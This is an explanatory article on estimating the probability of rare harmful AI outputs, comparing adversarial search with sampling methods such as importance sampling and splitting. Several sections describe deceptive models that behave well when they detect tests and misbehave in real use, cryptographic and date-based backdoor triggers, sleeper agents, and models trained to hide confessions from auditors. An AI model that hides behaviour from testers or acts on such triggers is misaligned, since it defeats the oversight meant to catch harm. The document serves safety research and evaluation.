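# Estimating the probability of rare harmful AI outputs as an alternative to adversarial search

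## What does it mean to estimate the probability of an output too rare to see?

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how likely an AI model is to fail when failures are so rare that a practical number of test runs will probably never show one. A failure is any output or behaviour that the tester has specified as bad, such as a recipe for chlorine gas or a command that deletes a company's database. Most safety testing looks for inputs that make the model fail. Low probability estimation instead aims to produce a probability of failure, ideally even when nobody has found such an input.

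A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, it passes the tokens through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and the last of them yield a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. Software around the model then picks the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the software always picks the token with the highest logit (argmax sampling, or sampling at temperature 0), the same prompt always gets the same answer. Chatbots usually turn the logits into probabilities instead and draw a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers.

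Developers train models to do well on average, and usually test them by their average score on examples held back from training. DeepMind (2019) contrasted this with robustness, meaning acceptably high performance even in the worst case. Which standard matters depends on how much harm one bad output can do. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is to improve average performance, from high-stakes settings, where a single failure may be catastrophic. A translation model that botches one sentence in ten thousand is still good enough to use, but an agent that wipes a hospital's records in one session out of ten thousand is not, even though either failure would barely change an average score.

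The usual remedy in the high-stakes case begins with adversarial search, or red-teaming, in which people, other models or gradient-based algorithms look for inputs on which the model fails. (A gradient shows which small change to the input would push the output closest to failure.) Adversarial training then trains the model on those inputs so that it learns to handle them. Both techniques rely on examples of failure, but as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often that failure occurs.

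### The quantity itself

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give a formal definition with three ingredients. A model M turns an input x into an output M(x). An input distribution D assigns a probability to every possible input. A test C takes the output and returns 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The quantity to estimate is

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random draw from D.

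The probability is the fraction of outputs that would fail if someone kept feeding the model inputs sampled at random from D.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls C a "catastrophe detector" and illustrates the formula with an AI engineering assistant. In this example, x is a project description, M(x) is the action the assistant suggests, and C flags any action that would cause large-scale harm. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, so a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian doesn't count. But the formula also works when C is any other yes-or-no property of the output that a computer can check, and the checker can itself be a model. Wu and Hilton give the example of asking GPT-4 whether code output contains bugs and counting a yes as a failure.

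When GPT-4 judges whether an output contains a bug, the estimate is the probability that GPT-4 answers yes. This is close to the probability of a bug only to the extent that GPT-4 is good at spotting bugs. ARC acknowledges that nobody currently knows how to build a catastrophe detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never trigger. The input distribution D matters just as much, because a model's failure probability is defined only for a given distribution, and choosing one that resembles real use is a separate problem.

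For their experiments, Wu and Hilton simplified the problem so that every part of it was exactly defined. Their model runs at temperature 0 and produces one token. A failure means that this token is an arbitrarily chosen target t, which happens exactly when t's logit exceeds all the others. The inputs are random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in no sensible order, with each position independent of the rest. A single token is not a realistic harm, and Wu and Hilton concede that a simple filter would stop one. But this setup needs no judge to decide whether an output is a failure, and brute force can supply the true probability for comparison.

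Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, kept this set-up but restated the event in terms of activations. The model outputs t whenever its final activations fall inside the region of activation space where the last step of arithmetic gives t the top score. So one can estimate the same probability in two very different ways, by looking for the rare event among input strings or by looking at how close ordinary activations come to that region.

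### Random inputs and random answers

In the single-token setting, the model is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the inputs. A deployed chatbot or agent also samples each token at random, and much recent work studies only this second source of randomness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat the distribution of inputs that elicit harm and the distribution of outputs for any one input as separate axes of safety evaluation. They hold a prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's answer would be harmful. Yang and colleagues do the same, and note that the fixed prompt may be innocent or hostile.

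If p(x) is the chance that the model fails on prompt x, then the overall failure probability is the average of p(x) over the input distribution. At temperature 0, p(x) is either 0 or 1, so the average is the share of inputs on which the model fails.

The same average can describe quite different models, however. An average of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always fails and the rest never do, or that every prompt fails one time in a million. In the first case, adversarial search has a bad prompt to find, and repeating an ordinary question is harmless. In the second, no prompt is worse than any other, so anyone who retries often enough will get the failure, while a tester who tries each prompt once will almost certainly miss it. Two papers can therefore both report a probability of 10⁻⁶ for quantities that aren't comparable.

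Real models seem to lie between these extremes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that many queries have a small but nonzero chance of producing the behaviour they tested for, including queries the model nearly always refuses. They account for both kinds of randomness by measuring p(x) for each query in a sample and then studying how p(x) varies from query to query.

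### Why counting does not work

The obvious way to estimate any of these probabilities is to run the model n times on fresh random cases, count the failures, and divide by n. This is naive sampling, which statisticians call Monte Carlo, and on average it gives the right answer. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) stress the advantage that its accuracy depends only on n and the true probability p, not on the problem's number of dimensions or the shape of the set of failing cases.

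Estimating a failure probability p from the fraction of n runs that fail is unreliable when p is small. Each run fails independently with probability p, so the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n, and the typical error is the square root of that. Dividing the typical error by p gives the error as a share of the true value. For small p this is close to 1/√(np), which grows as p shrinks if n stays fixed.

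The product np is the number of failures the tester should expect to see. An accuracy of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If failures occur once in a million runs, that means about 100 million runs, and if they occur once in a billion, about 100 billion. If each run is a one-minute agent session, 100 million runs take about 190 years of machine time.

With too few runs, the estimate does worse than get a little fuzzy. Take a true probability of one in a million and a tester who can afford 100,000 runs. About nine times in ten the tester sees no failures and reports zero. Nearly all the rest of the time there is exactly one, and the report is one in 100,000, ten times too high. No result within reach is close to the truth. Wu and Hilton put the boundary at roughly 1/n: well below it the count is almost always zero, and a zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.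 (A run of zeros does rule out large probabilities, and upper confidence limits make precise how large.)

Wu and Hilton's experiments show the limits of brute-force sampling. Their target tokens had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To measure these, they ran each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs from each of eight input distributions, which was feasible because the models had only one, two or four layers. A one-in-a-billion token still turns up only about four times in such a sample, so by the formula above, its measured "true" probability has an error of nearly 50%.

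### Why something so rare still matters

Users can encounter failures that testers never see, because users run far more cases. Jones and colleagues write that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

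The same calculation applies to much smaller deployments. If queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is 63% after a million queries and 95% after three million. Angell and colleagues use the same example, with a million queries a day, and observe that the model would produce one harmful output a day on average. This expected count closely approximates the chance of at least one failure only when it is well below 1.

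All of this assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, and they may not. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use, can make a negligible failure routine without any change to the model. For example, if an odd phrase that triggers the failure appears in one prompt in a million, and somebody posts it on a forum as a way to get round the model's refusals, it could soon appear in one prompt in a thousand. Wu and Hilton give such "jailbreaks" as one cause for worry. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model has learned an aim that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations.

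### Where the problem came from

Engineers have long needed to estimate the probabilities of events without waiting for them to happen. Beck and Zuev give the examples of a building in an earthquake and an aircraft in turbulence. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied this tradition to neural networks, mostly image classifiers. They were responding to formal verification, which tries to prove that no input within some range can make a network violate a given property. They objected that verification doesn't show how common violating inputs are when they exist, and that proving there are none takes too much computation for networks of useful size. They argued that a carmaker deciding whether to release an object detector will probably never have a perfect one, so it needs to know whether the probability of a violation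 is below a tolerable level.

To estimate that probability, they adapted multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951 that replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. The method scores each input by how close it comes to a violation and keeps the top tenth. It then generates similar inputs that still meet the cutoff score, keeps the top tenth of those, and repeats. Six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million, though each step involves only a one-in-ten event.

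Webb and colleagues tried splitting on a small network that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. Verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated. Naive sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for naive sampling. Webb and colleagues caution that when a capable adversary picks the inputs, the nearest violating input may matter more than how common such inputs are. Distribution shift makes this caveat more pressing.

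ARC took up the problem for a different reason. Its 2024 essay considers a deceptive model that appears benign and avoids catastrophic actions whenever it detects a possible test. Adversarial search would probably find nothing wrong with such a model. But the model might mistake a test for real use once in a very large number of cases. ARC argues that its failure probability would still be far higher than an honest model's, because catastrophic actions are too complicated to take by accident. Even a crude estimate of that probability could then distinguish the two. The method would, however, have to produce the estimate without first finding an input that causes a failure, whereas splitting still has to reach one. Wu and Hilton's paper, also from ARC, followed within weeks as a first experimental test.

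The work on fixed prompts came after that, most of it in 2026, and Liu and colleagues still describe rare-event analysis for language models as at an early stage. Part of the reason is that checking a method that uses less compute still requires a lot of sampling. Yang and colleagues tested events as rare as one in a billion on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They report that they could not use larger models because measuring their estimator's spread over hundreds of events required too much sampling.

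## What does a failed search for bad inputs prove?

An adversarial search that finds no failing inputs proves only that this team found none with these methods and this budget. Failing inputs may still exist, and the empty result doesn't show how common they are. A search that does find one proves that the model can fail, and anyone can check this by running the input again, at least if the model runs at temperature 0.

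There are too many possible inputs to try them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The small models that Wu and Hilton tested have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives about 10⁹⁴ such strings. A machine that had tried a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 10⁶⁴, and real prompts are usually much longer than 20 tokens. Searchers therefore use gradients or hunches to look for inputs they expect to cause harmful behaviour. The worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

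A successful search puts only a trivial lower bound on the probability of failure. If every 20-token string is equally likely and a search finds one that makes the model fail, the failure probability is at least 10⁻⁹⁴. The real figure could be one in a thousand, if the string belongs to a huge family of similar strings that also cause failures, or exactly 10⁻⁹⁴, if no other string does.

A search that finds no failures also supports a less definite conclusion than a random sample that finds none. If 1,000 random draws produce no failures, a failure rate of one in ten is practically ruled out. The same result from 1,000 hand-picked inputs doesn't limit the failure rate in this way, because the inputs don't represent any stated distribution. Most people would still find it reassuring, since the searchers were looking for weak spots, but how reassuring it should be depends on how good they were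 at finding them, which is hard to measure.

Search still has advantages over a probability estimate. When it finds a failing input, engineers can reproduce the failure, diagnose it and train on it. Search also doesn't require an assumed input distribution, which is the part of an estimate that a tester is most likely to get wrong. If a prompt makes an agent delete a database, that is a defect however rarely the prompt occurs. When the concern is deliberate misuse, the effort a search takes also roughly indicates how much effort an attacker would need.

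### Redwood's injury filter

A 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was an early test of how far search can go. The task was to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with a sentence in which nobody got hurt. One model wrote candidate sentences. A second, a classifier with 304 million parameters, scored each candidate for injury and blocked any that scored above a strict threshold. The system failed if a sentence describing an injury got through.

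The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. First, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. Then GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier also scored as safe. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the injury score and suggested substitutes that would lower it.

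Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44 (95% confidence interval 31 to 67).

The team also tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that nobody had designed to fool them, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and an intermediate version missed three. The time needed for an attack had doubled, but the failure rate on ordinary inputs did not visibly change. It may well have changed, but counts of two and three are too small to show it. Ziegler and colleagues note that measuring the failure rate of such reliable classifiers by random sampling takes very large samples, and they suggest using the splitting method of Webb and colleagues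 instead.

The 26-minute figure is also an unreliable measure of the classifier's strength, because it partly reflects the contractors' habits. They tended to submit borderline cases, such as injuries that a sentence only implied. When the researchers used the same tool with different tactics, they constructed more blatant failures.

### How a clean search can mislead

The Alignment Research Center lists three ways a model can behave catastrophically after adversarial training, one of which is that users stumble on inputs nobody tried. Training against one kind of attack would reduce this risk more if it also protected a model against other kinds, but Wu and Hilton describe that transfer as generally weak. Such training can even make a model more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues,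 2024), this happened to most versions of an image classifier trained against small, bounded changes to the pixels.

Testers can also miss inputs that attackers later find by searching harder. ARC notes that people often jailbreak AI systems shortly after release, despite the developers' efforts. It suggests treating the red team as a distribution over inputs. What a red team tries depends partly on chance, such as who is working that day, which idea comes up first, and which random seed a program starts from, so repeating the exercise would produce different inputs. Testers can then estimate how likely the red team was to find a failure, instead of only recording whether it did. This is the same failure probability as before, but over the red team's inputs instead of ordinary ones.

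Suppose each attempt to find a bad input has a one-in-10,000 chance of success. A team that makes 1,000 attempts will find nothing about nine times in ten, but outsiders who then make a million attempts of the same kind should expect about 100 successes. The team could not have predicted this from its failed search alone. It could have done so with an estimate of the per-attempt probability, but only for outsiders who use the team's methods, because a new method draws from a different distribution.

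ARC still worries about the deceptive model described earlier, which behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Current models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It scored their answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These scores don't measure whether models raise the question unprompted or act on the answer.

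There is some evidence that models act on their awareness of being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, removing awareness of the test from a model's reasoning reliably increased misbehaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing such awareness, misaligned actions became more likely in some test scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

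An AUROC of 0.89 still allows many mistakes. A model that misbehaved whenever a conversation seemed more likely to be real than a test would misbehave during tests fairly often, and a decent search should catch it. It would be much harder to catch if it waited until it was nearly certain the conversation was real. ARC adds that a model could also get past testing without recognising tests, by misbehaving at random at a constant rate too low to show up in training. Since models usually spend far longer in use than in training, it would probably misbehave eventually.

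### Triggers that no search can reach

In some cases a failure certainly exists and no feasible search will find it. The clearest example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. Computing a hash takes a fraction of a second, but for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a given hash. Changing one letter of the text scrambles the whole hash, so a searcher can't tell whether a guess is close, and gradients don't help. Wu and Hilton's example is SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

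Finding a failure and estimating its probability can be very different problems. For example, a model might behave well unless the hash of its input starts with 100 binary zeros. About one input in 10³⁰ would make it misbehave. At a billion tries a second, finding one would take around 40 trillion years on average, even though more than 10⁶³ of the possible 20-token strings would cause the failure. But anyone who understood the rule could calculate the failure probability immediately by treating the hash as random.

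Nobody will hit that trigger by accident either, but a similar one could be used deliberately. Someone could choose a secret phrase, compute its hash and build only the hash into the model. Testers couldn't recover the phrase even if they found the hash, but whoever chose it could use it at any time. ARC describes a similar case in which a deceptive model misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve one day. Estimating the probability of harm on random inputs would not help much here, because the estimate would be correctly tiny while the danger came from someone entering the trigger on purpose. ARC concedes that its ideas for choosing better input distributions would not catch every such case.

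Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* gives a less artificial example, in which a model works out the current year from every input, perhaps from the dates on newspaper articles. The model does exactly what its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different. To expose this by search, testers have to write an input that makes the model infer that it is 2032. Changing the dates on old articles probably won't work, because the rest of the text won't fit. For instance, the articles might name a president who is unlikely to be in office by then. A capable model could detect the mismatch and infer that it is being tested.

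Hilton proposes getting around this by randomising whatever the testers don't know. They can't predict who will be president in 2032, but they can fill in the name at random, and do the same for other details. Most of the resulting documents will be unconvincing, but a few might get everything right by chance. Suppose the model checks three details and random filling gets each one right once in a thousand tries. Then one document in a billion passes all three checks. A million test documents would almost certainly all fail to trigger the bad behaviour, but the distribution still includes documents that would trigger it, and a good enough estimation method could detect that small probability without producing one of them.

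A member of Hilton's audience objected that testers may not know which details to randomise, since they can't foresee what the model will respond to. Hilton replied with the president example, which helps only when testers already suspect that dates matter. Asked whether the chosen distribution would resemble the dangerous one, Hilton said that adversarial training has the same problem, because it also needs someone to think of plausible situations. That seems right. Testers who randomise don't have to get every detail right, but they still need roughly the right idea.

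In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built a model much like Hilton's, training it to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. A hidden rule like this, in which a trigger sets off bad behaviour, is called a backdoor. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it. Adversarial training is supposed to correct examples of bad behaviour, which are hard to produce without the trigger.

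Training on a red team's successes can also hide a problem without fixing it. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave models hidden behaviours and found that many readily confessed when asked. To make the models harder to audit, they collected conversations in which red-teaming had drawn out a confession, rewrote the answers to remove it, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For some models, they also mixed in examples of the hidden behaviour. The researchers were trying to conceal the behaviours, so their work doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training has the same effect. But a developer who measured progress by the red team's success rate could think such a model had been fixed.

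### Searching the activations instead

If testers can't produce the input that would trigger bad behaviour, they can change the model's activations directly. Hilton's model presumably has a pattern of activations that represents "it is 2032". Pushing the activations towards that pattern might trigger the bad behaviour without a convincing newspaper. Latent adversarial training repeatedly alters activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

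Casper and colleagues split the network in two at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns the input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns activations into an output. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the activations, and the training solves

min over the weights of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ],

where y is the desired output, the loss measures how far the model is from producing it, and ε caps the size of the perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that it adds δ to the input.

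Their 2024 results were encouraging for images and mixed for text. They planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, then retrained it on data without the triggers. On a score combining ordinary accuracy with robustness, latent adversarial training improved the classifier 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both against 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and against backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image. The advantage was 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features of the image and about 1% on Redwood's injury data. With a 7-billion-parameter chat model, latent adversarial training removed backdoors better on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of either method strengthened a backdoor.

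Sheshadri and colleagues used perturbations that pushed the model towards a particular kind of bad behaviour, rather than away from good behaviour in general as Casper's did. They tested this training on five backdoored language models from an earlier project, without using the triggers, and a separate model scored the answers for safety. Before training, the five scored between 1.3 and 3.4 when the trigger was absent. With its trigger present, one of them scored −12.9. Standard preference training raised that only to −8.7, but adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7. In the least successful case, the score rose from −4.6 to −4.3 with standard training and to 0.0 with latent attacks.

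Sheshadri and colleagues go further than their experiment supports when they suggest that this solves the sleeper-agent problem. They didn't test Hubinger's models, their own had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they had to know roughly what the bad behaviour looked like. Another of their experiments shows that a search can miss bad inputs. They trained a model to resist jailbreaks and ran six kinds of attack on it, three of which had a measured success rate of zero. They then found ways past its defences by hand.

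Che and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025. They took 65 versions of a language model that various methods had trained to forget hazardous biology, and tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the input and six on the activations or weights. Latent adversarial training didn't stand out. Against one forgetting method, the best input attack recovered up to 34% accuracy on a biology test, and when latent adversarial training was added to the same method, it recovered up to 39%. (Guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored 70%.) Models that were vulnerable to attacks on their activations also tended to be vulnerable to input attacks. Attacks that briefly retrained the weights usually did better than the best input attack, so testers can use their success as a cautious guide to what an unknown input attack might achieve.

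That guide is still not a failure probability. Casper and colleagues note that some activation patterns can't arise from any real input, so a perturbation that makes the model fail doesn't prove that a failing input exists, which is the one thing an ordinary search can prove. The size of the perturbation also doesn't indicate how often real inputs would have the same effect. Of two equally large perturbations, one might correspond to one prompt in a hundred and the other to no prompt at all. Casper and colleagues found the size hard to interpret or to choose on principle. To estimate a probability from any of these searches, a tester needs to know how likely each failing case was under the original input distribution.

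## How does importance sampling turn a search for failures into a probability?

Importance sampling lets testers search where they expect failures and then correct for having searched there. They draw inputs from a substitute distribution, called the proposal, that makes failures common. Each failure counts as a fraction of a failure, and the more the proposal raised the probability of that input, the smaller the fraction.

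The correction comes from a short piece of algebra. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability, μ, is the total probability of all the failing inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, so

μ = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x).

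The sum on the right is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x) over inputs drawn from q. A tester can therefore estimate it by drawing N inputs from q, running the model on each, adding up the importance weights p(x)/q(x) of the inputs that fail, and dividing by N. If an input is 1,000 times more likely under the proposal q than under p, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average, the estimate equals the true failure probability for any q that gives some chance of being drawn to every failing input that can occur under p. The choice of q determines how many samples the tester needs.

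### A four-token example

Suppose a model fails only when four particular tokens appear in four particular positions of the prompt. The original distribution puts each token in its position independently with probability 0.01, so μ = 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Naive sampling would take about 10 billion runs to produce 100 failures.

A proposal could put each of the four tokens in place with probability 0.5, fill those positions with other tokens in their usual proportions the rest of the time, and leave the distribution of the rest of the prompt unchanged. All four tokens would then appear together in one sample out of 16. Each of those samples has a weight of (0.01/0.5)⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying that by 1/16 gives the correct probability, 10⁻⁸. About 1,500 samples are enough for 10% accuracy.

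A proposal that always put the four tokens in place would do better still. Every sample would fail with a weight of exactly 10⁻⁸, so a single run would give the answer with no error at all. The general form of this ideal proposal is

q*(x) = p(x) F(x) / μ.

Samples from q* are all failing inputs, in the same relative proportions as under p. Writing down q* requires knowing which inputs fail, as well as μ, the failure probability the tester wants to estimate. Drawing inputs from p and keeping only the failures would produce samples from q*, but this is naive sampling and would still take 100 million runs per failure on average.

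Yang and colleagues, who apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs, split the estimator's variance into two parts that show what a practical proposal should aim for:

variance = (μ²/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ].

Here r is the share of the proposal's samples that fail. D measures how much the proposal changes the relative probabilities of failing inputs, and is zero if it makes them all more likely by the same factor. The ideal proposal has r = 1 and D = 0. The four-token proposal has r = 1/16 and D = 0, which gives a relative error of √(15/N).

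An ordinary search for failures is meant to raise r, with no constraint on D. In the talk described earlier, Hilton gave this as a difference between estimating the probability of failure and adversarial training, which may concern one adversary who finds bad inputs in a particular way. A proposal has to cover the failing inputs broadly. If it concentrates on a tiny subset, the rest get huge weights and the estimate becomes erratic.

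### Favouring tokens that raise the target's logit

Wu and Hilton built two proposal distributions for their single-token setting, where t is the target token. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the input positions independent, as in the original distribution. It changes only how likely each token is at each position, favouring tokens that increase the logit of t.

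It finds those tokens with gradients. For each position in an input, the gradient approximates how much t's logit would change if a different token stood there. One backward pass through the network gives this approximation for every token in the vocabulary at every position, whereas trying each swap would take a separate run. Averaging over many inputs gives token x_i at position i a score, s_i(x_i). Its new probability is

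q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T),

rescaled so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1. The constant T (a "temperature", though unrelated to the one used for sampling answers) controls how strongly the scores count. At T = 1, a token with an original probability of 0.01 and a score 4.6 higher than all the others ends up with a probability of about 0.5, as in the four-token example. A higher T keeps the proposal closer to the original distribution.

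The definition is circular, because the scores are averages over inputs drawn from q, and q depends on the scores. ITGIS deals with this by improving the two in turn:

1. Set all the scores to zero, which makes q the same as p.
2. Draw 256 inputs from the current q, run the model on them and compute the gradients.
3. Add up the weights of any failures in the batch to get an estimate of μ.
4. Blend the new gradients into the scores, with older batches counting for progressively less.
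5. Recompute q and return to step 2, for 256 batches in all.

The final answer is the average of the 256 estimates. The first batch is just naive sampling and almost always contributes a zero.

ITGIS handles combinations of tokens badly. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. Because ITGIS samples each token independently, it cannot favour matching pairs in general. It could make a match likely only by favouring a few particular tokens in both positions, which would make every other matching pair less likely.

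### Walking through the inputs

The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores the input as a whole. Its proposal is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the logit that the model gives to t on input x. Matching pairs now get the credit they deserve, because the model itself has processed the full input. The difficulty is sampling from q. Turning these values into probabilities means dividing by their sum over all possible inputs, and there are far too many to add up.

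The standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids the sum by taking a random walk from input to input. Each step of MHIS picks a random position and uses the gradient there to choose a replacement token, favouring tokens that seem likely to raise t's logit. It then divides the new input's probability under q by the old input's, and corrects this ratio if the swap is more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. The unknown sum appears in both probabilities, so it cancels. If the corrected ratio is at least 1, the walk moves to the new input. If the ratio is below 1, the walk moves with that probability, and when it doesn't move, it counts the old input again. In the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to q(x).

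Wu and Hilton adapted their method of choosing replacement tokens from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients to find jailbreak prompts. An attacker wants only one prompt that works, so the attack can keep whichever swap helps most. The walk sometimes accepts a swap that lowers the logit, so it can move from one group of failing inputs to another. They ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each because those still depend on the starting point, and kept the next 2,048, for a total of 65,536 inputs.

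The weights also need the unknown sum, and this time it doesn't cancel, so MHIS estimates it from the recorded inputs. The final estimate works out as

μ ≈ [ sum of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over the recorded inputs that fail ] / [ the same sum over all the recorded inputs ].

This is the share of recorded inputs that fail, weighted so that inputs with higher target logits count for less. If T were so low that every recorded input failed, the two sums would be equal and the estimate would be 1, regardless of the true probability. The walk therefore also has to spend some of its time among ordinary inputs. Wu and Hilton report that the method they use to estimate the unknown sum makes little difference in practice, and that most of the error comes from other steps.

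Both methods need a suitable T, which Wu and Hilton chose by trying nine values on 100 target tokens that were more common, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Someone estimating the chance of a real harm would need a similar set of more common events for choosing T, and would have to assume that the best T for those events also suited the rare one. With T chosen this way, both methods beat naive sampling, and MHIS did better than the other method on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

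MHIS takes a lot of compute because every suggested swap needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, even if the walk then rejects it. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, added a quick gradient-based test that discards poor suggestions before the model runs on them. This cut the running time by 16.4% on Wu and Hilton's one-layer model, with similar accuracy, and also saved time on the two- and four-layer models. On GPT-2, a larger model, both the original method and the faster one gave estimates far from the true values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low because, with about 65,000 model calls, the walk rarely reached inputs that produced the rarest tokens; cutting the running time by one-sixth would do little to fix this.

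### Which searches can supply a probability

The identity works for any q, whether or not it comes from gradients. Wu and Hilton conclude that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler, provided someone can compute the weights. Computing an input's weight requires knowing how likely the search was to produce it and how likely it was under the original distribution.

Only some searches can supply the first number. If a language model writes the attack prompts, the probability of a prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the software can record as it generates them. The attacks that Redwood's contractors wrote can't be weighted, because nobody knows how likely a contractor was to type a particular sentence. A program that always returns the same prompt has a q of 1 for that prompt and 0 for all others, so the estimate is only the probability of that one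 prompt, the trivial lower bound described earlier.

The second number is easy to compute for Wu and Hilton's random strings, but there is no formula for it for the prompts that people really send. Parulekar and Liu count this need for exact input probabilities as a drawback of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution, since it can generate prompts and compute their probabilities. The estimate would then apply to that model's prompts, which may differ from real ones.

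### The failures a proposal misses

Suppose the model in the four-token example also has a second kind of failure that nobody knows about. It depends on other positions in the prompt and has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The proposal doesn't change how those positions are sampled, so it doesn't make this kind of failure more common. The true failure probability is now about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the unknown cause.

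A tester who draws 10,000 samples will see about 625 failures of the first kind. About 99% of the time, the tester will see none of the second kind and will report a probability of roughly 10⁻⁸, which is 100 times too low. The error calculated from the samples will be only about 4%, so the tester will see nothing wrong in the results.

In the other 1% of runs, a failure of the second kind turns up. Its weight is 1 on average, over six million times the weight of the first kind, so it adds an average of one in 10,000 to the estimate. These estimates are usually far from the truth too, and on average about 100 times too high. Averaged over all possible runs, the estimate is still the correct 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, but that is little help to a tester who does only one run. The proposal is even worse than naive sampling here, because the weights of the second kind of failure vary so much. With 10,000 samples,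 its true typical error is about 38 times μ, compared with about 10 times μ for naive sampling.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, meaning that the proposal gives some failures too little probability relative to their original probability. The effective sample size, a common check on importance sampling, drops when a few samples carry most of the total weight. In the example, all 625 observed failures have identical weights, so they get a perfect score on this check. Yang and colleagues warn that unsampled failures can make the true variance arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high. Training a proposal to produce more failures can also worsen under-coverage, since it may favour the kinds it finds first and make the others rarer.

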